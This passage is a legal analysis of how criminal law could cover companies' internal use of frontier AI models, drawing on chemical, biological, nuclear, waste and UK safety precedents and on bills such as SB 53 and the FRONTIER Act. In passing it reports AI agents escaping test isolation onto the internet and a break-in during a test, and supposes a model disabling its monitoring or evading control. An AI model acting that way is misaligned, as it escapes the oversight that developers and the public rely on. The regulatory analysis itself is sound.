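Permissions are easier to prove than motives, because access records normally show what staff allowed a model to do and when. A statute could forbid a company from letting a model start training runs, or change the code that trains its successor, before the company has tested that model. This would apply directly to automated AI research. However, a company could avoid the rule by having agents write the experiments and an employee start them. The model would never have permission to start a run, and one employee might approve hundreds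 a day. An older model with the necessary permissions could also take instructions from the new one. A drafter could add "directly or through a person or another system", but those words might cover an engineer who merely took the model's advice.

A permissions test would also cover evaluators, who sometimes have to grant dangerous permissions. To learn whether a model would sabotage a training run, someone must give it the chance, preferably on a worthless run. Models can also obtain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they got onto the internet. An offence based on the permissions a company granted would not have covered that incident, while one based on what the model was able to do would have punished an honest mistake about isolation.

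Scale can mean users, agents or computing. Agents are a poor unit, since one can do many jobs in turn and a company can easily change how it counts them. Computing is better. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it processes. Suppose the invented model uses 500 billion parameters per token and each agent processes 100 tokens a second around the clock:

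- One token takes about 10^12 operations.
- The 20,000 agents together perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, or 1.7 × 10^23 a day.
- They would reach a cap of 10^24 operations in about six days.
- The 50 evaluators, each running one session around the clock, would use only about 6 × 10^21 in their 14 days.

The cap seems to separate the two groups only while the evaluators work by hand. If they launched 10,000 agents, roughly the number OpenAI launched in its July tests, they would exceed the cap in under 12 days. So a cap low enough to stop the research quickly would also stop a large safety test. A company could evade the cap by dividing the work among affiliates, or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one and running that instead. The early RAISE texts addressed imitation by counting such copies as frontier models even if their own training was below the threshold.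 One agent with access to the training code may also matter more than a thousand writing documentation, and no cap would account for that difference.

Time is the simplest test. The 14-day pledge combines a time test with a purpose test, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer. The pledge would change nothing in the invented example, because the evaluators' work takes up the whole 14 days. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation would end on 30 April or 30 May, before the agents start work on 1 June.

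Research can also continue on the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For that reason, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates from the AI Futures Project's model that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

A company could also manipulate the date on which training ends. It could declare a model finished early, then keep training it during the wait and call that a minor update. Or it could use the model for research before training ends, since a wait that starts "after training" doesn't literally forbid this. If every update restarted the wait, a model that the company retrained weekly would never become available. And if the wait covered all work, staff could not use the new model to repair security flaws that it had just found.

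None of these tests would work well as the sole boundary of a crime. Permissions come closest to identifying AI research, so the definition of an offence could list a few of them. A limit on computing could stop a company from calling months of work a test, and what happens to the output could settle many doubtful cases. A waiting period could be added to any of these, but alone it would determine only when research may begin.

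### The research exemption in US chemicals law

US chemicals law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before it starts making a new chemical commercially. Small quantities for research are exempt, under conditions the EPA set in a 1986 rule.

EPA's *Exemption for research and development* (2024) attaches conditions about quantity, supervision and notice:

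- The company may make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development. The regulations set no weight. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs.
- A technically qualified person must use the chemical or directly supervise its use. This has to be someone who understands the risks and is responsible for controlling them.
- The company must review what it knows about health risks and warn the people working with the chemical, including researchers elsewhere to whom it supplies it. Labels, posted notices and letters are all acceptable.

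The review of health risks is not required if all the work takes place in a contained laboratory that isn't used for production, and the staff handle the chemical as carefully as they would any substance of unknown toxicity. Developers that test models in an isolated environment could get similar relief from paperwork, but they should not get more than that, given the failures of isolation at OpenAI and Anthropic this year.

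The exemption ends if the company uses any amount of the chemical for another commercial purpose, with narrow exceptions such as impurities. Companies don't apply for the exemption, but according to EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, whoever claims it has to prove that it applies, and genuine research generally consists of specific, monitored tests within a planned programme. The 50 evaluators would fit that description, but the 3,000 coders would not, because they are using the model for ordinary commercial work.

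There would be a good case for exempting the agents, however. The Act's exemption covers research on "another substance" and research for developing a product. If "model" replaced "substance", those words would exempt 20,000 agents developing a successor. The quantity condition might not exclude them either, if the research needed that many.

Chemicals law can allow such a wide exemption because the danger comes mainly from exposure, which tends to grow with quantity. A gram in a laboratory is usually safer than a tonne in a factory, whatever the research is for. In AI research, the danger that Stix and colleagues describe comes partly from the research succeeding. Quantity is also harder to control, because a company with one copy of a model can make thousands more at almost no cost.

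A drafter should therefore borrow the EPA's conditions but narrow the purpose that the exception allows. It could cover tests of the model itself, run in an isolated environment under a named, qualified person who has written notice of the known risks. The test could use no more computing power than it reasonably needed, and the company could use the output only for the test and to fix dangers the test revealed.

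A criminal statute should assign the burden of proving a testing exception carefully. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make a defendant prove a defence, as long as the prosecution still had to prove every element of the crime. A legislature could likewise make the defendant prove that the use was testing. A company with good records could meet that burden, but an engineer who had left the company and lost access to those records might not. It would be fairer to require the defendant only to produce some evidence of testing, and then require the prosecution to prove that the use was not testing.

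### Why there may be no first day

The dates in the invented example are unrealistically neat. In a real company, use can spread from one engineer's bug fix to a whole team's daily work without anyone deciding to put the model to work.

The number of users, the model's permissions and the company's reliance on it can each grow separately. Kwon and Casper also point out that seemingly minor changes to the model can add up to quite different abilities between one quarterly report and the next. Part of a system may still be under test while another part is in daily use.

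Without a clear line between testing and use, it is difficult to enforce any duty that a company must perform before use. A prosecutor who alleges that the company skipped a risk assessment has to show when it should have carried one out. The defence can answer an early date by arguing that the model was still under evaluation, and a later one by arguing that use had begun months before, under a different manager. It is also hard to prove what someone knew when use began if nobody noticed at the time that it had begun.

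There is also no exact point at which a person becomes drunk, so every US state makes it an offence to drive above a fixed blood-alcohol level, usually 0.08%. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know it and police can test for it. A law could similarly use a fixed amount of computing or a fixed number of users to mark where internal use begins.

Chemicals law creates a starting point by requiring a company to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical for commercial distribution outside the research exemption. If a statute similarly required developers to file a dated declaration before using a model outside testing, a prosecutor could prove that a company was using the model this way without having filed, and would not have to identify the day that use began. The statute would still have to define testing clearly, because a company that believed it was only testing would see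 no reason to file.

### Where "internal" ends

The contractor in the example is hardest to classify under SB 53. The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to a "third party" but did not define that term. The contractor's engineers seem to be third parties because they work for another company, even though they use the developer's accounts and work on its software. If they are, the developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time it gives them access.

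The developer would reply that a pilot is a kind of evaluation. SB 53's exclusion for evaluation depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, and "primary" is much looser than SB 1047's "exclusively" or the EU's "sole". If the engineers spent three days a week testing the agent and two days doing paid work with it, the exclusion might still apply.

SB 1047 and the early RAISE texts largely avoided this problem by applying the same ban to the developer's own use and to making the model available, so it made little difference whether the contractor counted as internal. A drafter who covers both has to define "internal" only if the penalties or exceptions differ.

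In their whistleblower sections, those bills also treated contractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they assessed critical risks. Pistillo cites a similarly broad definition of internal use by Acharya and Delaney, under which a model is still internal if the company lets a few outside experts use it. His example of a more specialised internal model is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as used by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, two separate companies with the same parent, Alphabet.

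SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by or shares an owner with another. Affiliates' revenue counts in deciding whether a developer is large, but the definition of deployment doesn't mention affiliates. A sister company might therefore count as a third party. If a ban applied only to "developers", a group could avoid it by training a model in one company and running it in another that had trained nothing.

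SB 1047 and early versions of RAISE included a partial remedy that required courts to disregard corporate structure if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to limit liability and the structure would otherwise frustrate penalties, damages or injunctions. That clause might help an attorney general collect money, but it would be a weak basis for convicting a company that the offence did not cover. A criminal statute should therefore include affiliates in its definition of the developer.

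Outside evaluators need the same protection as the company's own, or the law would discourage independent testing. The distinction between the two is already blurred, as Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators of the kind he proposes for legislation. A sensible rule would treat people as internal when they use the developer's systems, under its supervision, for its work. A contractor who used the model outside those systems to serve its own clients would then count as external, even if its contract said otherwise.

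### Whether "extensively" gives fair notice

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and to limit the discretion of those who enforce it. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors with a fine or imprisonment for paying less than the current daily wage in the "locality". Wages varied, and nobody could say how far a locality extended, so people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

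"Extensively" has the same weakness. As Kwon and Casper point out, it could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses it, or how far it relies on the results. The 3,000 coders' use is extensive by any of these measures, and the 50 evaluators' use is not. But if 200 employees used the model twice a week for a month, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that use was extensive, and the text wouldn't settle the question.

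A law can still depend on a matter of degree, as the Supreme Court accepted for criminal antitrust law in *Nash v. United States* (1913). *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) arose after a truck carrying a dangerous chemical exploded in New York's Holland Tunnel. The regulation required drivers to avoid tunnels and congested streets "so far as practicable", and the Court allowed the prosecution to go ahead, partly because the government had to prove a knowing violation. But hauliers could compare routes and had long experience of which were practicable, whereas AI companies have no comparable understanding of what counts as extensive use.

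*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) explains why the word is tolerable in SB 53 as it stands. The Court allowed vaguer language in laws with civil penalties and in business regulation, because companies can get advice or ask officials what a rule means. It also held that a business whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge the law for being vague as applied to others. The company with 20,000 agents would therefore have a weak challenge even to a version with criminal penalties, though it could cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Court said that a vague law isn't valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct.

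*Johnson* is more favourable to the ban in SB 1047. The Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury because it made judges assess an imagined typical version of each crime. The Court did not doubt that juries could apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did. A law against running a model despite an unreasonable risk might therefore survive a vagueness challenge, although juries would still find the risk hard to judge.

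Adding "wilfully" to an offence based on extensive use would help with notice, since a person who knows that conduct is illegal can hardly claim surprise. But jurors would still not know how much use is extensive, and prosecutors would still be free to decide which companies' use qualified. The Court rejected that kind of discretion in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), a case about a law requiring people to show police "credible and reliable" identification.

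A company's own safety framework might define the word, for example as use by more than 500 people. That company could hardly complain that it lacked notice, but the same conduct would be a crime at one developer and lawful at another. It would be better to put a number in the statute, such as use by more than 100 people or more than 10^23 operations in any 30 days, not counting exempt testing. On the figures assumed earlier, the 20,000 agents would pass the limit on operations in about 14 hours.

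## Existing crimes for dangerous work on private premises

Criminal law already covers dangerous work that involves no customer and no public release. In the United States, a scientist who knowingly keeps anthrax bacteria in a freezer without registering them commits a federal crime, and so does a company that knowingly stores hazardous waste behind its own factory without a permit. In Great Britain, a court can convict an employer of exposing the public to a risk even if nobody gets hurt. A developer therefore can't object in principle to an offence that covers work inside its own buildings, though it could argue, correctly in some respects, that a model is unlike anthrax or waste.

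The table compares five such crimes. Prison terms are the maximum for an individual without previous convictions.

| Subject | Prohibited act | Mental state | Prison | Research | What inspectors can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed biological agents (US) | Possession without registration | Knowledge | 5 years | Researchers must register | Vials, inventories |
| Nuclear material and facilities (US) | Possession without a licence; for facilities, also use | Wilfulness | 10 years; life if meant to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Licence with lighter regulation | Material they can weigh and detect; operating records |
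| Hazardous waste (US) | Treatment, storage or disposal without a permit | Knowledge, but courts disagree about whether it extends to the permit | 5 years | Short permits for experimental treatment | Drums, samples, shipping papers |
| Genetically modified organisms in containment (UK) | Use without the required assessment, notice or consent; defying a stop notice | None stated | 2 years | Covered like other work | The laboratory, a register, risk assessments |
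| Risk to non-employees (UK) | Running a business in a way that exposes them to risk | None; the employer can prove that it took all reasonably practicable steps | 2 years | Covered like other work | The workplace, documents, answers from staff |

Fines under the US statutes can exceed the amounts written in them. The figure in the Atomic Energy Act, for example, is $10,000, but a general sentencing law raises the maximum for most federal felonies to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. Only the maximum based on gain or loss would matter to a developer whose unlawful research was worth billions, and a jury would have to decide how much the company had gained.

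### Possession without permission

The offence for biological agents is the simplest of the five. Under section 175b(c) of the US federal criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), a person who knowingly possesses a "select agent" without registering can go to prison for up to five years. Select agents are germs and toxins that federal regulations list as especially dangerous, including anthrax bacteria and ricin. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone planned an attack or that anything left the laboratory. The wording is less clear about whether the defendant must have known the registration was missing.

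Researchers have to register like everyone else, apart from a few exemptions in the regulations, so courts rarely need to decide what counts as research. A related offence, by contrast, carries up to ten years in prison for possessing any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify. The jury then has to judge the defendant's purpose, as it would under a ban on internal use of frontier models with a broad research exception.

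The registration offence also depends on an accurate list. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, Congress created section 175b after the September 11 attacks. In 2004 Congress tied the section to two numbered parts of the regulations, but the regulations listed ricin in a third part. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for that reason in 2018, and the next year Congress amended the statute to refer to the regulations as a whole. If an AI offence relied on an agency's list of models, charges could be dismissed for the same reason whenever the agency reorganised its rules.

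Congress treated smallpox virus more severely. Anyone who knowingly makes, possesses or uses it without the health secretary's authority faces at least 25 years in prison. The definition includes derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, so a laboratory can't escape the law by editing the virus slightly. Legislators might want a similar rule for modified AI models, but there is no accepted measure of similarity between models. Light retraining can change nearly all of a model's parameters by tiny amounts, and a smaller model trained to imitate the original may share none of them.

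Federal regulations let officials inspect registered laboratories without notice and require the laboratories to keep inventories. An unregistered collection can stay hidden much longer. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. People who didn't know about the vials could not have been guilty of knowingly possessing them. A developer might forget an old copy of a model on a backup drive, which is one reason to criminalize running the model but not storing a copy.

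Nuclear law has separate licence requirements for dangerous material and for the facilities that use it. Section 2077, in govinfo's edition of the Atomic Energy Act, prohibits possessing "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, without a licence. Section 2131, in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor or certain other nuclear facilities without one. Congress added "use" to section 2131 in 1956. Neither section requires a sale, so a company that built a reactor only for its own experiments would need a licence.

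In govinfo's March 2026 text, the penalties apply to wilful violations of either section, including attempts and conspiracies. Wilful breach of certain regulations and orders carries up to two years in prison. Under a separate offence, individual directors, officers and employees of firms that build commercial reactors or supply their parts can go to prison for knowingly and wilfully breaking a rule, if the breach significantly impaired a basic component or could have done so had nobody detected it. An AI statute could apply the same idea to a manager who switched off a required safeguard, even if a colleague noticed in time.

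Research reactors also need a licence, but *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, in the text current in 2026, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allow. According to the notes in govinfo, Congress in 2019 let holders of research licences sell services and energy, provided that these sales recovered no more than 75% of the facility's annual costs. A revenue limit can separate research from business at a reactor, but it wouldn't work for internal AI use, where the company benefits from faster research and may never sell anything.

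The distinction between material and facilities fits AI better than a simple ban on possession would. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would correspond to the plutonium, and a running system with tools and permissions would correspond to the reactor. But plutonium is scarce and gives off radiation, and the Commission stations inspectors at commercial power plants. An inspector at a data centre could not tell by looking at the racks of chips whether they were running a licensed model.

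### Waste and the missing permit

Hazardous waste law is a more ordinary example, because the defendant may be a repair shop or a town council. Under 42 U.S.C. § 6928(d), a person who knowingly treats, stores or disposes of listed hazardous waste without a permit faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)* gives the same figures and notes that they double for a repeat offence.

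Courts disagree about what the defendant must know about the permit. In *United States v. Johnson & Towers* (1984), two employees of a New Jersey company that repaired large vehicles faced charges after chemicals flowed from its yard into a creek. The Third Circuit held that the offence applied to employees as well as owners, but only if they "knew or should have known" that the company had not complied with the permit requirement (University of Houston Law Center copy of the opinion). In *United States v. Hoflin* (1989), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a public works director whose department had buried drums of old paint, and ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew there was no permit.

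The disagreement arises because the clauses about breaking a permit's conditions require a "knowing violation", but the clause about having no permit does not repeat "knowing". The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, took the difference to be deliberate. If Congress copied this wording into an AI statute, an engineer in San Francisco who started a model on a manager's instructions might be guilty even if she assumed the company had its permit. Drafters could avoid that result by stating explicitly that the mental state requirement applies to the lack of a permit.

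A separate crime, knowing endangerment, carries up to 15 years in prison for someone who breaks these rules while knowing that doing so puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only what the defendant actually knew or believed counts, not what colleagues knew. But jurors may infer knowledge from evidence that the defendant took steps to avoid finding out, which would help in prosecuting an executive who told staff not to send her test results. The imminent-danger requirement would exclude most internal AI use, because the harms that Stix and colleagues fear build up over months.

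Federal waste rules also give prosecutors a start date they can prove. A large producer may keep waste on site for up to 90 days without a permit, and must mark each container with the date it began filling it. Knowingly falsifying or destroying such a record is a crime under the waste law, punishable by up to two years in prison. A similar dated record of a model's first work outside testing would partly solve the problem of proving when that work began.

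The law gives research little special treatment. The EPA can permit an experimental treatment facility to operate for a year and renew the permit up to three times. A defendant charged with knowing endangerment can also argue that the endangered person knew the risks of a professionally run experiment and consented. That defence could apply if a dangerous model endangered an employee who tested it on his own computer, but not if it endangered the public outside the building.

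Under 42 U.S.C. § 6927, anyone who handles hazardous waste must give officials information about it on request and let them in at reasonable times. Inspectors can then open a drum and send a sample to a laboratory. The business usually has little use for the waste, so under a ban on unpermitted storage it pays only for proper disposal. A frontier model may be the most valuable thing its developer owns, and a permit rule that delayed its use would cost the developer far more.

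### Contained use of modified organisms

European law on genetically modified organisms separates work behind barriers from release into the environment, much as writers on AI separate internal use from release. A 2009 EU directive covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, and a 2001 directive covers deliberate release. Directives take effect through national law, so whether a breach is a crime varies from country to country. The *competent authority policy statement genetically modified organisms*, from HSENI, Northern Ireland's safety regulator, matches the region's regulations to the articles of the 2009 directive, from the initial risk assessment to the consent for more dangerous work.

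*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* set the rules for the rest of the UK. They define contained use as growing, storing, destroying or otherwise using modified organisms behind physical, chemical or biological barriers that limit contact with people and the environment. They don't apply where release or marketing needs separate consent. A laboratory has to comply even if it never intends to sell or release anything, and the regulations cover universities and their students as well as companies.

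Before starting, someone responsible for the work must have the risks assessed and take expert advice on the assessment. The assessment puts work with micro-organisms into one of four classes, from negligible risk to high risk. What happens next depends on the class:

- For any class, the user must first notify the authorities of the premises and wait for an acknowledgement.
- For class 2, the user must also notify them of the work. At premises new to that level of risk, work can begin after 45 days unless the authorities object.
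- For classes 3 and 4, the user needs written consent. The authorities have 90 days to decide if the premises are new to such work, and 45 days if they are not.

Breaching these duties is an offence under the 1974 health and safety law, punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The regulations specify no mental state, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the laboratory knew it had to notify anyone. Under the regulations, anyone with the authority to decide whether the work takes place, or with control over its planning or conduct, can be responsible, and more than one person can be responsible for the same work. In an AI company, that wording would cover the executive who approved a project and the researcher who ran it.

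Most contained use is research, so an exemption for research would leave little to regulate. US law exempts small quantities of new chemicals used in research, but the British rules instead reduce the paperwork by accepting one notification for a "connected programme of work", a series of activities that form a coherent whole. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could report 20,000 agents working on a successor model as one programme instead of filing a notice for each experiment.

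The regulations also require the laboratory to review its assessment at once if the work changes significantly, and to inform the authorities immediately of changes or new information that may significantly affect the risk. It must keep the assessment for at least ten years after the work stops. The authorities can order it to suspend the work at any time, and an appeal doesn't delay the order. Much of what laboratories notify goes into a public register, though officials can leave out commercially confidential details and anything that would harm national security. An inspector can therefore compare what is in the building with what the laboratory has notified.

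This scheme would make most of the argument about testing and use unnecessary for the invented developer described earlier. The company would notify the authorities before the 50 evaluators started, and again before 3,000 employees used the model for coding. If officials placed automated AI research in class 3, the company would need consent for the 20,000 agents. The 90 days allowed for a first decision match the top of the range that Amodei has suggested for a waiting period in legislation, but here officials would spend the time examining a particular project.

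A laboratory must immediately inform the authorities of a significant, unintended release that endangers health or the environment. An equivalent rule for AI models would have required OpenAI to report this year's Hugging Face break-in as soon as it understood what had happened, even though the agents were only supposed to be taking a test.

### Risk without injury

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the broadest of the five. It requires every employer to run its business in a way that ensures, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that people it doesn't employ are not exposed to risks to their health or safety. It isn't limited to particular substances or technologies, so it applies to museums as well as chemical plants.

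The leading case on exposure involved the Science Museum in London. Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, includes a minister's statement that the museum faced a charge under the Act after an inspection of its water cooling plant. The cooling towers on one of its buildings contained the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by inhaling droplets of contaminated water. Nobody was known to have fallen ill. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown an actual risk to the public.

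The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction on 9 March 1993. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the judges read "risk" as the possibility of danger, because requiring actual danger would have made a central part of the Act largely ineffective. The prosecution only had to show that people outside might have breathed in the bacteria, not that anyone had.

An earlier case shows why that reading helps prosecutors. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. The safety regulator prosecuted the university under the 1974 Act and argued that the virus had travelled through a duct. The defence disputed the route, and magistrates acquitted the university. A prosecutor who blames an internal model for a particular harm could face the same difficulty, because the defence would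 look for another explanation at every step. A prosecutor who only has to prove exposure to a risk avoids much of that argument.

Later judgments made the offence even easier to prove. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove only that the employer had failed to achieve the safety the Act requires. The employer then has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. *R v EGS Ltd* (2009) concerned a nine-year-old boy who was crushed to death after he reached through the gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button. The trial judge threw out the charge against the company that automated the gate, partly because he thought the risk had not been foreseeable. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that the prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that the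 company could have foreseen it or had caused the death.

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* has no exception for AI, so it already applies to developers that employ people in Britain. A company that let an experimental agent control equipment in a chemistry laboratory near neighbours might commit an offence even if it never released the model. No such prosecution is known. Under another section of the Act, directors and managers can also be liable if their consent or neglect led to the company's offence. The Act's penalty schedule allows up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

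Inspectors have wide powers under the Act to enter workplaces and ask for information. The official *Explanatory Notes* to a 2008 amendment confirm that it is an offence to disobey an inspector's requirement, such as an instruction to leave a site undisturbed after an incident. It is also an offence to stop someone else from answering an inspector's questions. In the museum's case, an inspector could take a sample of water.

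Section 3 has two serious limits for internal AI use. First, it protects only health and safety, so it does not cover stolen data or a lost technological lead. On the known facts, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been an offence under it. Second, the prosecution's advantages are weaker where nobody has been hurt. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope said that the prosecution must then identify the particular risk, which is likely to need more evidence than a bare assertion. Alleging only that a model might be scheming would therefore not be enough.

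American courts might also resist the wording. The court in *Boyce Motor Lines* upheld a similar phrase partly because the government had to prove a knowing violation. Section 3 does not require proof of knowledge, and it makes the employer prove what was reasonably practicable. A US legislature could probably also put that burden on the employer by making reasonable practicability a defence, in line with *Patterson*, but judges would closely scrutinize a prison sentence for a risk that the defendant had not noticed.

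### Where models differ from hazardous materials

The US crimes covering germs and waste can be enforced because an expert can examine the material and identify it. Ricin, for example, can be identified however it was made. Most US bills define a frontier model by the computation used to train it, which can't be determined reliably from the finished weights. Two models of the same size may have been trained with very different amounts of computation. To prove that a model was over the threshold, a prosecutor would need training records or staff who remembered the training run.

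Models are also harder to count, because copying one leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would a vial missing from a freezer. The invented developer's model, with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Living organisms are a closer comparison than plutonium because they also multiply, but a culture needs time to grow and a suitable environment, which stored weights do not. Running thousands of copies does require many chips and a lot of electricity, which gives inspectors something physical to look for.

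The greater difficulty is that experts disagree about how dangerous automated AI research is. Doctors knew how legionnaires' disease spread before the Science Museum was prosecuted, so the court had only to decide whether the possibility of infection was enough to convict. In a case about AI research, one expert might tell the jury that a model capable of improving its successor endangers everyone, while another might call it a fast programming tool. Under a licensing law, a regulator could settle the question in advance by naming the activities that need permission, though it would have to do so while experts still disagreed.

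A model's danger also depends on what its developer allows it to do. The same weights could summarise documents on an isolated computer in the morning and have administrator access to the company's network by the afternoon. The danger of hazardous materials depends on their surroundings too. Two pieces of plutonium that are safe apart can start a chain reaction when someone brings them together, and a modified virus is far less dangerous in a sealed cabinet than on an open bench. But physical surroundings usually change slowly enough for an inspector to see them, while an employee can change a model's permissions in seconds and change them back before anyone visits. For AI, the evidence of containment would mostly be access records, which the company normally controls.

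Models can also get out by finding a fault in the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A virus may leak through a damaged filter but doesn't search for one, so a laboratory can test its filters once and expect the result to hold for a while. A developer would have to retest its isolation with each more capable model, and might learn of a weakness only when the model exploited it.

### The closest precedent

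The UK regulations on contained use are the best precedent for an offence that covers internal AI use. They apply to work that never leaves the premises, including research. Unlike a simple ban on possession, they also allow for changes to that work. Laboratories have operated under such rules for decades, so neither a legal duty to tell officials before starting dangerous private research nor a prison term for ignoring it would be new.

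Section 3 could be used without defining a frontier model, and under the Science Museum case prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was harmed. But a jury would have to decide how dangerous the work was, the question on which AI experts disagree most. The US biological offence avoids that question and requires knowledge, and an American drafter could copy that requirement. Its ban on possession is a poor fit, because it would criminalise someone who only stored the weights.

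The contained-use regulations' system of risk classes does not carry over to AI. Each class has a table of containment measures, such as airlocks and filtered air, based on long experience of how organisms infect people and escape. Laboratories propose a class for their own work, and officials can check it against that experience. There is no agreed table for AI that links what a model can do to the controls it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both misjudged how isolated their tests were this year, and a regulator would have had little basis for correcting them in advance.

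A legislature could still adopt the duty to notify and the power to stop work, which depend less on that science. Several AI bills already contain registration or order provisions. Making it a crime to put a model in the wrong class would be premature, because a company could honestly choose a class that most experts accepted, only for a test to prove them wrong a few months later.

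## Choosing the event that triggers criminal liability

A criminal law covering internal use has to specify the event that turns lawful work into a crime. The four main candidates are running a model dangerously, running it without registering, defying a government order to stop, and causing harm outside the company. The choice largely determines what a prosecutor must prove and who is likely to be prosecuted.

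The possible defendants in this example work at the invented developer described earlier. Suppose its evaluators report in March that the new model sometimes tries to switch off its monitoring. A vice-president reads the report and still lets the model's agents work on the training code. A research manager plans the experiments, and on 1 June an engineer types the command that starts 20,000 agents. Anyone who checks the logs can identify the engineer at once, but she may never have seen the report.

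| Trigger | What the prosecutor must show | Likeliest defendant | Suitable mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | The risk was unreasonable when the model ran, and the defendant saw it | The vice-president | Recklessness |
| Use without registration | The law covered the company and its model, the company used the model, and no registration was on file | The company, or an officer responsible for filing | For individuals, knowledge that the registration was missing |
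| Defying an order | The order existed, the defendant knew of it, and the forbidden work continued | Anyone who carried on or told others to | Wilfulness |
| Harm | Someone suffered the harm, the company's model caused it, and the defendant saw the risk | The company, or a manager who removed safeguards | Recklessness |

### Dangerous use

A ban like the one in SB 1047 applies from the first day, even if no official has noticed the danger and no one has been harmed. It also covers a company that has filed all its paperwork but still runs a model it has good reason to think is dangerous.

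It would also produce the hardest trials. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was unreasonable on 1 June, even though nothing might have gone wrong and experts might disagree. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It would have independent assessors judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An assessor can give a professional opinion on that, but a jury would have to weigh possible medical discoveries against possible mass deaths before deciding whether to convict. The bill sensibly attaches no criminal penalty to this test.

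Recklessness is probably the lowest mental state that would be fair to require. The evaluators' report would be the main evidence that the vice-president saw the risk. The engineer would usually not be liable, nor would the manager if nobody had sent him the report. Negligence could cover all three, but it would punish people for misjudging a question on which specialists disagree. But a recklessness standard also gives executives a reason not to read evaluations and evaluators a reason to write them vaguely.

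A statute could punish particular acts, such as disabling required monitoring or skipping a required test. Those acts leave records, and a jury would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But somebody would first have to write the safety rules, and the offence would not cover any danger the rules omitted.

### Use without registration

Failure to register is much easier to prove. The prosecutor needs the government's register and evidence that the company was running a model the law covers. The FRONTIER Act copies the registration duty in New York's amended RAISE Act almost word for word, but raises the civil penalty from $1,000 a day to $10,000. Twenty days without a disclosure statement would cost $200,000 instead of $20,000.

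The federal statement, like New York's, identifies the company but doesn't describe its models. A prison term for omitting identifying information would be disproportionate. A prison term would be easier to defend if it applied to the kind of dated declaration discussed earlier, which a developer would file before using a particular model outside testing.

The two laws also define a large developer differently. New York's definition depends only on revenue, which must exceed $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over 36 months. A research company with modest sales and high costs could therefore be subject to the federal duty but not New York's. A company with almost no sales would be exempt from both, however much it spent. This is awkward for a law about internal use, because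 a developer that never releases anything may have nothing to sell.

If the federal bill passed, it would probably displace New York's duty under the RAISE Act. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names that act among the state laws the bill aims to override.

The company is the natural defendant in a registration case because the duty to register falls on it. If a legislature wanted to prosecute individuals, the statute should state that they must have known the registration was missing, since engineers are not expected to check the federal register before starting work. Without that provision, the statute would risk repeating the disagreement over waste permits.

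A registration duty also creates some criminal liability without any new offence. It is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A company that filed nothing would face a civil penalty under the FRONTIER Act, while an executive who deliberately filed a false statement could be prosecuted under existing law.

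### What the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that this work presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out an attack or similar crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

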